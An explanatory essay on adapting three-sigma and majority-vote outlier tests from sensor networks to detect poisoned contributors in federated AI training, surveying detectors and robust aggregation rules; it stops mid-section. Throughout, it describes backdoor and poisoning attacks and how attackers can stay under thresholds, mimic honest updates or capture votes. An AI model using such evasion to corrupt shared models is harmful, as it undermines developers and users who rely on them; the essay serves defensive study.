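# Can a three-sigma, majority-vote test from sensor networks detect poisoned contributors to AI training and preference labelling?

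## The sensor-network rule and what it assumes

A wireless sensor network is a group of small battery-powered devices, or nodes, that measure their surroundings and combine their measurements by radio into one result, such as the average temperature of a field or the location of an event. Nodes break, and attackers can tamper with them because they are often left unattended. One defence is to expel any node whose reading lies more than three standard deviations from the readings of most of its neighbours.

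Developers of AI models face a similar problem. Some models now learn from many separate contributors, which may be people, machines or AI agents. These contributors supply either updates (changes to the model's parameters, which each contributor computes from its own data) or preference labels (judgments of which of two AI answers is better). A contributor is poisoned if its submissions are deliberately wrong or if somebody who wants to change the model controls it. Researchers have used the three-sigma test, which flags any value more than three standard deviations from a reference value, to look for such contributors. How well the test can work for this purpose depends on how closely contributors to AI training resemble sensors.

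### Why three standard deviations

The mean of a set of readings is their sum divided by their number. The standard deviation, written σ (sigma), measures how widely the readings scatter around the mean. It is calculated by squaring each reading's distance from the mean, adding up the squares, dividing the total by one less than the number of readings, and taking the square root. Squaring gives distant readings a lot of weight. In an example from NIST's *Measures of Scale*, part of a statistics handbook from the US standards agency, a reading 2 units from the mean adds 4 to the sum, and a reading 10 units away adds 100.

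Many measurement errors follow the Gaussian, or normal, distribution, the symmetric bell curve that tends to arise when many small independent disturbances add up. About 68% of Gaussian values lie within one standard deviation of the mean, 95% within two and 99.73% within three, which leaves 0.27% outside, half on each side. A test that flags everything beyond three standard deviations will therefore flag some good readings as bad, and these are called false alarms. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, a text on statistical quality control, calculates an average of one false alarm in every 370 readings (1/0.0027).

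The number three is a convention. Factories have long monitored production with "control limits" set three standard deviations either side of the mean. NIST's *What are Control Charts?* describes the underlying risk level as purely arbitrary, and a manager willing to investigate more false alarms could set tighter limits. When a reading crosses the line in a factory, someone looks for a cause, but in a sensor network the device can be expelled. At a false-alarm rate of one in 370, a sensor that takes a reading every half second would cross the line by chance about once every three minutes.

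### Sen's protocol

Jaydip Sen combined the three-sigma line with a vote among neighbouring sensors in *A Secure Aggregation Protocol for Wireless Sensor Networks* (2010) and, with the same protocol and simulation, in *A Robust and Secure Aggregation Protocol for Wireless Sensor Networks* (2011). The protocol lets a network find an extreme value, such as its highest temperature, without sending every reading to a central collector. Such a result is easy to corrupt, because an attacker who holds one thermometer over a flame can raise the network's maximum to the highest temperature that thermometer can read.

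Each node keeps a running estimate of the network-wide maximum, stored as a mean and a variance (σ²), which records how uncertain the estimate is. The node revises the estimate when it takes a measurement or hears from a neighbour. To save battery, it broadcasts the result only when the change would make a noticeable difference to its neighbours. Sen merges two nodes' estimates with covariance intersection, a formula that works without knowing how much of their data the estimates share. For a single number such as a maximum, the formula keeps the estimate with the smaller variance. A compromised node could therefore push a false value through by attaching a very small variance to it, so the scheme depends heavily on the check made before merging.

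The check runs as follows:

1. A node receives a neighbour's estimate and compares it with its own. If the two differ by no more than three of the node's own standard deviations, the node merges them and carries on.
2. If they differ by more, the node marks the neighbour as a suspect and broadcasts a request to its other neighbours for their estimates.
3. If the suspect's estimate is also more than three standard deviations from those of most of the neighbours, the node treats the suspect as malicious, throws out its estimate and broadcasts a message that isolates it from the network.
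4. If not, the node clears the suspect and merges its estimate after all.

Suppose the true temperature is about 25°C, σ is 1°C and, for simplicity, each node's estimate is its own thermometer reading. Node A reads 25.0°C and receives 29.5°C from node B. The difference of 4.5°C exceeds the three-sigma limit of 3°C, so A queries its six other neighbours. They send 24.1, 24.6, 25.2, 25.3, 25.9 and 26.8. B's reading is more than 3°C from five of these six, a majority, so A isolates B.

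Now suppose A's thermometer is the faulty one. It reads 21.9°C, while B correctly reports 25.1°C. The 3.2-degree gap makes B a suspect, but the other six neighbours all report readings within two degrees of B's, so A must clear it. Without the vote, a node with a faulty thermometer would expel its working neighbours.

The vote also makes up for loose arithmetic in the first step. The one-in-370 figure applies when a noisy reading is compared with a known mean, but node A compares B's reading with its own, which is also noisy. The difference between two such readings scatters more widely than either reading does, by a factor of about 1.4, so two honest nodes will disagree by more than 3σ about 3.4% of the time, or once in 30 comparisons. The vote dismisses most of these false suspicions because the median of half a dozen readings varies much less than any one of them.

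The σ in the first step is the checking node's uncertainty about its own estimate, and nothing B transmits in that exchange can change it. (Sen does not say whose standard deviation the vote uses; the example uses 1°C throughout.) Most later versions for machine learning have no such figure and use the spread of the whole group instead. For example, *Kick Bad Guys Out!* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2023) scores every contributor to a shared model, computes the mean and standard deviation of all the scores in that round, including those of poisoned contributors, and removes anyone whose score is too far above the mean.

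Taking σ from the group can reverse the decision to expel B. The eight readings in the first example, including B's, have a mean of 25.8°C and a standard deviation of 1.7°C, most of which comes from B. B's 29.5°C is only 2.2 standard deviations above that mean, and the three-sigma limit rises to 30.9°C. A rule that takes σ from the group therefore keeps B, while Sen's rule expels it using the same readings and the same three-sigma threshold.

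Sen tested the protocol on a simulated network of 160 stationary nodes, scattered at random over a square 120 metres on a side. Each node had a radio range of 15 metres, which gives a typical node seven or eight neighbours. He drew the temperatures from a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 25°C and a standard deviation of 1°C, so the honest readings fitted the test's assumption by construction. He compromised 10% of the nodes in one run and 20% in a second. He reports a very high detection rate, with very few false positives or false negatives even at 20%, but he shows the rates only in graphs and gives no figures in the text. He also does not say how far the compromised nodes' readings were from the true temperature. This makes the result hard to interpret, because a node that reports 60°C is much easier to detect than one that reports 28.5°C.

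He reports that with 20% of the nodes compromised, the security check raised the nodes' energy consumption by 105.4% on average, because every suspicion sets off a round of requests and replies. That is a serious drawback for devices that run on small batteries.

### Robust distances and a vote

*Insider Attacker Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks* (Liu, Cheng and Chen, 2007) describes an earlier scheme for cases where σ is not known beforehand. The scheme aims to detect compromised sensors without any prior knowledge of normal or malicious behaviour. Each sensor listens to its neighbours and records measures such as the share of packets each one drops, how many it sends, how long it takes to forward them and what readings it reports. The sensor then calculates how far each neighbour is from the centre of the group on all these measures combined.

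The rule uses the Mahalanobis distance, which extends "number of standard deviations from the mean" to several measures at once and allows for correlations among them. With a single measure, the squared distance is ((x − μ)/σ)², where x is the reading, μ the mean and σ the standard deviation, so the three-sigma threshold is 9. With more measures, an honest sensor's squared distance follows a chi-square distribution, provided that honest behaviour is Gaussian. A sensor becomes a suspect when its squared distance exceeds a chosen percentile of that distribution.

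Outliers distort the mean and standard deviation used to detect them, as B's 29.5°C illustrates, and several outliers together can hide one another, which statisticians call masking. Liu and colleagues saw this problem, so they start from the median, the middle value, and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from the median. A minority of extreme values cannot inflate the MAD without limit. NIST demonstrates the difference with 10,000 random numbers from the Cauchy distribution, a bell-like curve with very heavy tails. Nearly all the numbers fell between −5 and 5, yet their standard deviation was 998, while their MAD was 1.16.

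From that starting point, Liu and colleagues build refined estimates of the mean and the variance. A reading more than 4.5 MADs from the median gets no weight in the mean, and a reading more than 3 MADs from the mean adds only as much to the variance as one exactly 3 MADs away. Even without these refinements, the median and MAD are enough for the eight temperatures. The median is 25.25°C and the MAD is 0.65°C. In a Gaussian distribution the MAD is about two-thirds of the standard deviation, so the estimated σ is just under 1°C, close to the true value, and B is again more than four standard deviations from the centre.

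The sensors then vote, as in Sen's protocol, but the vote serves a different purpose. Each sensor broadcasts its list of suspects, and a neighbour counts as an attacker if it is listed as an outlier in more than half of the announcements about it. A sensor that relies on second-hand reports about nodes two radio hops away first filters those reports by how ordinary the relaying neighbour looks. This filter uses the plain mean and standard deviation, even though Liu and colleagues reject both in the next step because they are too easy to distort.

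Their simulation was larger than Sen's: 4,096 sensors on a square field, three measures per sensor, and results averaged over 100 runs. The bad sensors also altered each value they passed on about a neighbour with a probability of one half. With 25% of the sensors misbehaving, the highest share in the test, the scheme still caught more than 90% of them, and adding attackers did not raise the false-alarm rate. To achieve this, sensors needed an average of at least 10 direct neighbours when they also used reports from two hops away, and at least 25 when they used direct neighbours alone. A sensor that has to estimate both the centre and the spread from nearby readings needs more readings than one that knows its own σ.

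In this experiment, honest sensors had means of 10, 15 and 20 on the three measures, with a standard deviation of 1 on each. Bad sensors had means of 30, 35 and 40, which puts them 20 standard deviations away, so a threshold of six or even ten sigma would catch almost the same nodes as a threshold of three. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that one can choose other means and variances only if the gap stays large compared with the standard deviations, and that detection suffers when a sensor misbehaves on only one of the three measures. The 90% figure is good evidence that robust statistics and voting can pick out flagrant attackers when they make up a quarter of the group, but it isn't evidence about subtle attackers.

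### Four assumptions

Both schemes need neighbouring nodes to measure the same thing, honest readings to be Gaussian, bad readings to lie far from good ones, and most of the nodes in each comparison to be honest. Liu and colleagues build all four conditions into their simulation, and Sen builds in at least three.

The requirement that everyone measures the same thing is the easiest to overlook, because it is nearly true for thermometers a few metres apart. Liu and colleagues state that sensors close to each other carry similar workloads, so they should behave alike under normal conditions. A difference between neighbours is evidence of a fault only if this assumption holds. When it doesn't, the test can't distinguish an attack from a correct reading that only one node is in a position to make. For example, a node beside a small fire might read 60°C while its neighbours a little further away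 still read 25°C. Sen's rule would isolate that node, even though the network's purpose is to report the highest temperature. The node would pass the vote if the fire were big enough to warm most of the neighbourhood.

The false-alarm rate of one in 370 assumes that honest readings follow a Gaussian distribution. If they follow another distribution, 3σ is still a definite distance, but that rate is no longer guaranteed. NIST gives an example using the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. When the mean count is 0.8, the probability of exceeding the upper three-sigma limit by chance is 0.009, compared with roughly 0.001 for Gaussian data. Heavy tails raise the false-alarm rate on both sides. If we know only that a distribution has a finite standard deviation, the guaranteed limit is one value in nine beyond 3σ. Even in Sen's own setting, the assumption is partly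 a convenience. The largest of many Gaussian readings has a distribution skewed towards high values, but Sen treats merged estimates as Gaussian to keep the calculation consistent.

The assumption that bad readings lie far out follows fairly naturally from the crude tampering Sen has in mind, in which somebody heats a sensor, shines a light on it or otherwise fakes its surroundings. Against an attacker who knows the rule and can choose the numbers, the test only limits the damage from each false reading. If B had reported 27.5°C instead of 29.5°C, node A would have merged the value without checking with other nodes. An error of up to three standard deviations may be quite tolerable in a temperature map. Whether a similar error is tolerable in a shared AI model depends on how much harm an attacker can do while staying within that limit.

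Honest nodes must make up more than half of the nodes whose readings the test compares in a neighbourhood. Once most of a node's neighbours are compromised, the attacker controls the vote. An attacker who chooses which nodes to compromise can take well over half of one neighbourhood with only 20% of the whole network. Both simulations instead scatter the bad nodes at random. Liu and colleagues also argue mathematically that the chance of a wrong verdict shrinks to zero as more sensors vote. Their argument treats the voters' assessments as a random sample from one distribution, which does not fairly describe voters who have agreed on their answers in advance.

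### From thermometers to contributors

The AI model behind a chatbot is a long list of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them step by step to improve the model's predictions on example data. In distributed training, many contributors share this work. In each round, every contributor starts from the same current model, trains it for a while on their own data and sends back an update. A coordinator (or the contributors themselves, by a common rule) then averages the updates and applies the result to the shared model. In federated learning, a form of distributed training meant for sensitive data, the examples never leave the contributors' own devices, so nobody else can inspect the data behind an update.

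Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used this method to train a 72-billion-parameter language model on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) over ordinary internet connections, with contributors free to join and leave. In each round, a contributor takes 30 training steps on its assigned share of the text, subtracts its new parameters from the old ones, compresses the difference more than 146-fold and uploads it. A program called a validator scores the submissions and selects which of them enter the average. *Agora* (2026) describes another open run, in which 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer graphics cards, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days. That model is too large for any single participant, so each contributor holds a piece of it and they pass intermediate results to one another. Open admission makes such projects possible with scattered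 hardware, but it also lets an attacker sign up.

Preference labelling usually comes later, once the model can already write. A developer has the model produce two answers to the same prompt and asks a labeller (a person or another AI model) which is better. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Training raises the scores of preferred answers and lowers those of rejected ones. In the most common formulation, the probability that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when A's score is two points higher. The developer then trains the main model to write answers that score well. Labellers don't change the main model's parameters directly, but false labels distort the reward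 model's scores, and the main model learns to write answers that the distorted scores favour.

To run a three-sigma, majority-vote test in either setting, one has to find a counterpart for each part of Sen's rule.

| Part of the test | Sensor network | Distributed training | Preference labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | An estimate of a temperature | An update, or a single score that summarises it | A choice between two answers, or a labeller's rate of agreement with others over many choices |
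| Neighbour | A node within radio range | A contributor to the same training round | A labeller who judged the same pairs of answers |
| Sigma | The node's own uncertainty | The spread of scores among that round's contributors | The spread of agreement rates among labellers |

None of the counterparts is exact. A temperature is one number, but an update to Covenant-72B contains about a billion even after compression, and no single three-standard-deviation threshold applies to them all. Han and colleagues get around this by scoring each contributor on the straight-line distance between its model and the previous round's shared model. This gives the test the one number per contributor it requires but discards direction, so two updates that pull the model equally far in opposite directions receive the same score. A preference label has the opposite problem of carrying too little information.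 It is a choice between two options, so a single label can hardly be an outlier in the way 29.5°C is, and a tester would need many labels from one person to have anything to measure.

In a sensor network, two nodes within 15 metres of each other measure the same air. Contributors to a training round share only a schedule, and how similar their honest updates should be depends on where their data come from. In Covenant-72B, the organisers hand out portions of common text collections, so contributors are somewhat like neighbouring sensors. In federated learning, each contributor's data reflect its own users, so honest updates may differ systematically (known as heterogeneous data). Labellers who judge the same pair of answers may honestly disagree about which is better, and a developer who collects only one label per pair has no other labels to compare.

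The hardest part of the rule to replace is σ, the standard deviation of honest readings. A thermometer's manufacturer can measure it by taking repeated readings in a bath of known temperature, then publish the result. Honest model updates and preference labels come with no such figure, so whoever runs the test must either estimate σ from all the submissions, including any poisoned ones, or first find some contributors to trust.

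## The case that the test carries over to AI training

Several research groups estimate σ from all the submissions, including poisoned ones, and report that the test still works. They think updates resemble thermometer readings because the scores that summarise honest updates cluster together, while an update poisoned strongly enough to change the shared model falls outside the cluster.

### CustodianFL

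The most developed example is CustodianFL, a detector that Han and colleagues describe in *Kick Bad Guys Out!*. They first posted the paper in 2023 and presented it in 2026 at a workshop of the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), a computer security conference.

In each round, the server that collects the models first checks for problems by comparing each contributor's new model with the shared model from the previous round and with the last model that contributor sent. It measures cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If any similarity falls below a set threshold, the server inspects the whole group more closely. Otherwise, it averages the models as usual.

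The closer inspection uses the distance scores described earlier. The server removes every contributor whose score is above μ + λσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that round's scores. The operator chooses λ, and λ = 3 gives the classic three-sigma rule. The server does not remove contributors for scoring far below the mean.

In Sen's network, neighbours shared the decision to expel a node. Here the server decides alone, and Han and colleagues do not assume that contributors can trust it. The server therefore has to issue a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic certificate that lets contributors confirm that it followed the rule without seeing one another's models. To limit the computation needed for the proof, both stages use only the second-to-last layer of the neural network. In the one that recognises handwritten characters, that layer holds 7,936 of the 1.2 million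 parameters. The server needs 33 seconds to produce the proof, and a contributor can check it in 3 milliseconds.

### The arguments for using it

By the central limit theorem, a sum of many small independent quantities tends towards a Gaussian distribution, whatever the distribution of each one. Han and colleagues use this to justify the three-sigma rule. They take it as known that the parameters of honest models are Gaussian when all contributors draw their data from the same distribution. When the data are heterogeneous, they argue that the parameters still tend towards a Gaussian because of the theorem, especially with 30 or more contributors. For smaller groups, they say that the noise from training on small random batches of examples often makes parameters roughly Gaussian in practice. Whether the theorem covers contributors with different data is a separate question.

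They also argue that combining thousands of parameters into one score smooths out irregularities. Their proof treats the squared distance as a sum of many independent squared differences. If all 7,936 differences had the same spread, an honest contributor's distance would typically be about 89 times the standard deviation of a single parameter, and would vary between contributors by only about 0.7 times that standard deviation. Nearly all honest contributors would score between 87 and 91 in these units, so even a modest extra distance would stand out.

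Han and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian scores, the chance of a false alarm is at most e^(−λ²/2)/(λ√(2π)). This bound is about 0.15% at λ = 3 and shrinks rapidly as λ grows.

The remaining argument, for testing only when something looks wrong, does not depend on the shape of any distribution. *FedSecurity* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark from an overlapping group of researchers, criticises nearly all existing defences for reducing accuracy even when nobody attacks, and notes that attacks are rare in practice. A detector that runs in every round therefore makes most of its mistakes in rounds without an attack. CustodianFL's similarity check is meant to avoid those mistakes.

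### A threshold of half a standard deviation

Han and colleagues tested CustodianFL on image recognition and on text from Shakespeare, usually with 10 contributors. They chose this number because practical applications, particularly between businesses, typically have fewer than 10. Depending on the attack, the poisoned contributors sent random parameter values, sent all zeros, trained on false labels, or tried to replace the shared model with one containing a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

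With four of the ten contributors poisoned and a similarity threshold of 0.5, the first stage was right at least 93% of the time about whether an attack was under way. Han and colleagues then compared values of λ from 0.5 to 3 over 100 rounds, with 40% of contributors poisoned. The best value was 0.5, and they used it in later experiments unless they stated otherwise.

This test is very different from the three-sigma rule. In a Gaussian distribution, about 31% of values lie more than half a standard deviation above the mean, so 600 submissions from six honest contributors over 100 rounds should produce about 185 false alarms. Against the random-values attack, however, CustodianFL removed all 400 poisoned submissions and no honest ones, because the poisoned scores raised the mean and left the honest scores below the cut-off.

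The result favours CustodianFL but only weakly supports the Gaussian argument. At λ = 0.5, Han and colleagues prove a limit of 70% on false alarms, which offers honest contributors almost no protection. The low threshold also makes the first stage essential, because if the server ran the second stage in a round without poisoned contributors, it could remove nearly a third of the honest contributors.

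Han and colleagues argue mainly from the accuracy of the finished model. Accuracy stayed close to the attack-free level with 20% and 40% of contributors poisoned, and the method also worked well with 40, 70 and 100 contributors. When 10% of contributors were poisoned, CustodianFL came closer to attack-free accuracy than five other defences under both the random-values and the all-zeros attack. These are fair tests against an attacker who wants to wreck the model, but accuracy is less informative about backdoors, because a successful backdoor leaves the model's ordinary answers unchanged.

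They also built a version for attackers who know the defence. Every contributor receives the previous shared model, so an attacker can use it to plan a model that scores well. The server therefore builds its reference from the current round, using a method called m-Krum to select the half of the submissions closest to their neighbours. In groups of 10 and 30 contributors with 40% poisoned, this version again kept accuracy near the attack-free level.

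### Paying contributors by the same rule

Several of the same researchers had used a similar test in a marketplace for training AI models. *Proof-of-Contribution-Based Design for Collaborative Machine Learning on Blockchain* (Buyukates, He and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme in which a model's owner pays people to train it on their private data, and a program on a blockchain releases the money. Contributors whom the detector classes as malicious receive no reward, so an honest contributor who is misclassified can lose income as well as influence on the model.

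Buyukates and colleagues cite the three-sigma rule but remove every contributor whose distance score is more than one standard deviation above the mean. They tested the detector with eight contributors over ten rounds. In one attack, three contributors sent random models. In the other, one contributor sent an enlarged backdoored model. The server detected every attack and removed the poisoned models with 100% accuracy in three of the four combinations of attack and network, and with 90% accuracy in the fourth. The experiment shows that the scheme can work, but it gives little idea of the error rate because it had so few contributors and such crude attacks.

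### Replacing the mean and standard deviation

Other researchers have repaired the test by using the median and MAD, as Liu and colleagues did for sensors. *TinyGuard* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) reduces each update to a "fingerprint", a short list of statistics such as the update's overall size, the share of that size in each layer and the proportion of values close to zero. The server finds the median fingerprint and measures each contributor's distance from it. It removes contributors whose distance is more than λ MADs above the median distance, where λ is usually between 2 and 3.

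The main tests of TinyGuard used 50 contributors, 20% of them poisoned, and four kinds of attack: random noise, reversed updates, enlarged updates and false labels. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the final model was between 95.3% and 97.7% accurate. TinyGuard averaged 96.7%, compared with 95.9% for an older method that discards the most extreme values of each parameter without flagging any contributor. The older method did slightly better than TinyGuard on three other combinations of network and dataset. TinyGuard's main advantage is that it needs less computation on large models.

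The detection figures are harder to interpret. Mahdavi and colleagues report a precision of about 0.80 with 50, 100 and 150 contributors. Precision normally means the share of flagged contributors who are poisoned, so one flagged contributor in five would be honest. But the figure stays between 0.798 and 0.800 as λ rises from 2.5 to 10, and such a large change in the threshold would normally change who gets flagged. In these runs 80% of the contributors were honest, so a detector that flagged nobody would classify 80% of them correctly. The match may be a coincidence, but they do not report what share of the poisoned contributors they caught, which would show whether it is.

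Mahdavi and colleagues also designed an attack in which the attacker had full knowledge of the fingerprint and tried to push the model in a harmful direction while imitating an honest fingerprint. When the attacker put little weight on imitation, the update's cosine similarity with the harmful direction was 0.33. With more weight on imitation, it fell to 0.07, which is close to no alignment. They conclude that an attacker cannot be both effective and inconspicuous, but they tried only one attack method and list backdoors and model replacement as untested.

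### Bringing back the vote

*CrowdGuard*, by Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022), is the closest counterpart to Sen's protocol. Contributors check one another's models and vote on which to exclude. Each contributor runs its own data through every model and records the output of every layer, using its own model as the benchmark, much as node A started from its own thermometer. All this happens in a secure enclave, a sealed part of the processor that prevents the contributor from copying anyone else's model.

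The contributor reduces the differences to one number per model and runs several statistical tests on these numbers, including a three-sigma check for outliers. If the tests indicate poisoning, it splits the models into two clusters, discards the smaller one and repeats the process until the tests find none.

Rieger and colleagues found a simple majority vote too fragile. If 49% of the voters are attackers who agree to clear every poisoned model, a mistake by one honest voter can let a poisoned model through. Their server therefore sorts the ballots into two clusters, discards the smaller one and adopts the most common ballot in the larger one.

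CrowdGuard correctly classified every model as poisoned or honest in nearly all the experiments, including one with 100 contributors of whom 49 were poisoned. The exception was the first round of training from a random starting point, when it accepted all the poisoned models, though the backdoor did not take hold. The three-sigma check is only one of several tests CrowdGuard uses, so these results don't show how well it would do alone. Each poisoned model also contained a backdoor that worked 100% of the time before averaging, which made the poisoned models easier to recognise. When attackers disguised their models more heavily, the backdoor became too weak to survive averaging.

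### Newer detectors and an outside test

Researchers have kept this kind of test but changed the score. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*, Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025) argue that distance is the wrong measure for a stealthy backdoor, because an attacker can match the size of an honest update. Their detector, AlignIns, measures an update's direction relative to the shared model and how often the signs of the update's largest values agree with the majority. It removes any contributor too many standard deviations from the median on either measure. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026) adopts a similar median-based score. *Detecting Atypical Clients in Federated Learning via Representation-Level Divergence* (2026) applies such a score to a problem closer to a broken sensor, in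 which one contributor out of ten has blurred, rotated or noisy images.

Most results for these detectors come from their own designers, but AlignIns has also been tested by the designers of a competing method. Kim, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning*, ran it against six backdoor attacks with 20 contributors, four of them poisoned. AlignIns held the backdoor's success rate below 1% in four of the attacks. In the other two, the rate averaged about 34% and varied greatly between runs, which would fit complete failure in one run out of three. One of the two was BadNets, a basic attack that adds trigger images to the training data.

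Kim and colleagues' method, SURA, gives the server ten correctly labelled images. The server trains each contributor's model to get these images wrong, measures how much the model's errors increase, and compares the increases using the median and MAD. SURA caught 95.2% of poisoned contributors and removed 1.65% of honest ones. Kim and colleagues set the cut-off by running the system without attackers and choosing the score that only 2% of honest contributors exceeded, which was 2.03. A Gaussian distribution would have given 2.05, so in this case honest scores were close to Gaussian at that point in the tail. The settings did not transfer well to a different network and dataset, where the average success rate of the backdoors rose from 0.53% to 26%.

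Shrestha and Joshi (2026), in *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening*, score each update by how much it changes the model's accuracy on 1,000 images held by the coordinator. They reject updates whose scores are more than 3.5 robust standard deviations below the median, and those that fail a separate check on size and direction. When 10 of 50 contributors trained on false labels, they rejected 95.8% of poisoned updates and kept 90.3% of honest ones. When they made the data vary much more between contributors, these figures fell to 88.6% and 76.9%.

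### What the view claims and concedes

The cut-offs in these systems range from 0.5 to 3.5 standard deviations. The table shows the false alarms that each cut-off would produce if honest scores were Gaussian, alongside the false alarms in the experiments.

| Detector | Cut-off | False alarms if scores were Gaussian | False alarms in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 0.5σ above the mean | 31% | None against the random-values attack |
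| Buyukates and colleagues | 1σ above the mean | 16% | No figure |
| Mahdavi and colleagues | 2.5 MADs above the median (about 1.7σ) | 5% | No figure |
| Kim and colleagues | 2.03 robust σ above the median | 2.1% | 1.65% |
| Shrestha and Joshi | 3.5 robust σ below the median | 0.02% | 9.7%, including the check on size and direction |

The view therefore does not depend on the three-sigma cut-off or its false-alarm rate. The defensible claim is that honest contributors resemble one another closely enough for a tuned cut-off to separate them from most poisoned ones. The evidence for this is good when attackers send random values or enlarged updates, and more mixed for backdoors. All of it comes from updates, since none of these systems tests preference labels.

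All of these detectors also depend on an honest majority. Han and colleagues assume that at least half of the contributors are honest, and Mahdavi and colleagues assume that fewer than half are poisoned. Rieger and colleagues require an honest majority in each round as well as in the whole population. A majority in each round is harder to guarantee when only some contributors take part at a time. Shrestha and Joshi, for example, select 10 of their 50 contributors for each round, and 10 of the 50 are attackers. With random selection, attackers make up at least half of the group in about 1.8% of rounds. Shrestha and Joshi acknowledge that their score is robust only while the median remains representative, which is not guaranteed in those rounds.

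## The case for limiting influence instead of naming culprits

In each round, a server running one of these detectors produces a list of suspects and a combined update, but only the update changes the model. Many researchers therefore skip the list and look for ways to combine submissions that give a good result even when some are poisoned. This approach, called robust aggregation, limits how far a minority of contributors can move the result.

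A plain average doesn't limit how much one contributor can change the result. Li, Xu and colleagues point out in *RSA* (2018) that a contributor who knows what the others sent can submit minus their sum, which brings the total to zero and stops the model from learning. In their method, the coordinator moves its value for each parameter a small fixed step towards each contributor's value. A value that is a thousand times too high has the same effect as one that is slightly too high, so the damage depends on how many contributors are poisoned and not on the size of what they send. Papers in this field call a contributor who may send anything at all "Byzantine", after a thought experiment about treacherous generals.

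### Four rules

Suppose n contributors send updates x₁ to xₙ, and the trainer assumes at most f of them are poisoned. The straight-line distance between two updates a and b is ‖a − b‖.

- The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately. For parameter k, the result is median(x₁ₖ, …, xₙₖ).
- The trimmed mean also treats each parameter separately. It drops the f largest and f smallest values and averages the remaining n − 2f.
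- Krum compares whole updates. The score of update i is Σ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 other updates nearest to it, and Krum adopts the one update with the lowest score. It needs at least 2f + 3 contributors.
- Clipping starts from a reference point v, such as the previous round's result, and moves it to v + (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖). An update within distance τ of v counts in full, and clipping shortens the pull of any other update to τ.

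For example, nine contributors might each propose a change to one parameter. The seven honest ones send 1.4, 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.3 and 2.5, which average 2.0. The two poisoned ones both send 10, and the trainer sets f = 2.

The median is the fifth of the nine values, 2.1. The trimmed mean drops 1.4, 1.8 and both tens, and averages the other five to get 2.16. Krum adds up each value's squared distances to its five nearest neighbours and picks 2.1, which has the lowest total (0.34). For clipping, with v = 1.8 and τ = 1, subtracting 1.8 from each honest value gives differences that add up to 1.4, and each ten counts as a difference of 1 instead of 8.2. The total is 3.4. Dividing it by nine gives 0.38, and adding that to 1.8 gives 2.18.

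| Rule | Poisoned values are 3 | Poisoned values are 10 | Poisoned values are 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 2.22 | 3.78 | 223.78 |
| Median | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 2.16 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| Krum | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Clipping | 2.18 | 2.18 | 2.18 |

A three-sigma test that takes σ from the group would keep both poisoned values whether they are 10 or 1,000, because masking leaves them only 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. A test based on the median and MAD would catch them at 10 but keep them at 3. The four rules give the same answer in all three cases without requiring anyone to identify the culprits.

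### What a robustness guarantee promises

*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) defines a guarantee that several later papers have adopted. A rule is (f, κ)-robust if, for every group of n − f submissions, the squared distance between the rule's output and the group's average is at most κ times the group's variance. Variance here means the mean squared distance from that average. The bound must hold for every group because the server does not know which one is honest. If the honest updates are identical, the output must match them exactly, and the more they differ, the more error the guarantee allows.

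The guarantee for one round leads to a guarantee for the whole training run. A gradient measures how fast a model's error changes as each parameter changes, and the honest contributors' gradients average to zero at the model that is best for them. Allouah and colleagues prove that, with a suitable step size, the squared length of this average gradient is at most 4κG² plus a term that shrinks as training continues, where G² is an upper limit on the variance of the honest contributors' gradients.

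This result assumes that fewer than half of the contributors are poisoned, because no rule could distinguish a poisoned half posing as the honest group from the real one. It also assumes that honest contributors differ by no more than some finite G, which the trainer may be unable to measure.

Allouah and colleagues also prove that no rule can achieve a κ below f/(n − 2f). Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, list formulas for the κ of each rule, which give these values:

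| Rule | κ with 10% poisoned | κ with 20% poisoned | κ with 40% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for any rule | 0.13 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.84 | 2.7 | 36 |
| Clipping, with the ideal τ | 1.0 | 4.0 | 79 |
| Median | 5.1 | 7.1 | 36 |
| Krum | 6.8 | 8.0 | 18 |

These are worst-case bounds, and a rule may do much better in practice. But the guarantee becomes very weak as the poisoned share nears one half. At 40%, it allows the trimmed mean to be wrong by six times the honest standard deviation (the square root of 36).

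The trainer also has to choose f, unless they use the median. Wang and colleagues show that, for clipping and for their own rule, underestimating f can make training diverge, while overestimating it weakens the guarantee. The cautious choice is the largest f below one half, which with 11 contributors means 5 of them.

If the trainer gives more weight to contributors with more data, the limit of one half applies to contributors' share of the weight rather than their number. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested eight rules on real medical data from groups of four or six hospitals. In a set of skin images, one centre held 53.4% of the training data, so the weighted median returned that centre's update every time. When that centre was the attacker, its poisoned updates reduced accuracy by 25.1 points, in addition to the effect of losing its honest data.

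### The limit set by honest differences

Now suppose the two contributors who sent 10 are honest, perhaps hospitals that treat a rare disease nobody else sees. The right answer is then 3.78, the average of all nine values, whereas it was 2.0 when the two were poisoned. The server receives the same nine numbers in both cases and must return the same result. The two right answers are 1.78 apart, so any result is wrong by at least 0.89 in at least one case.

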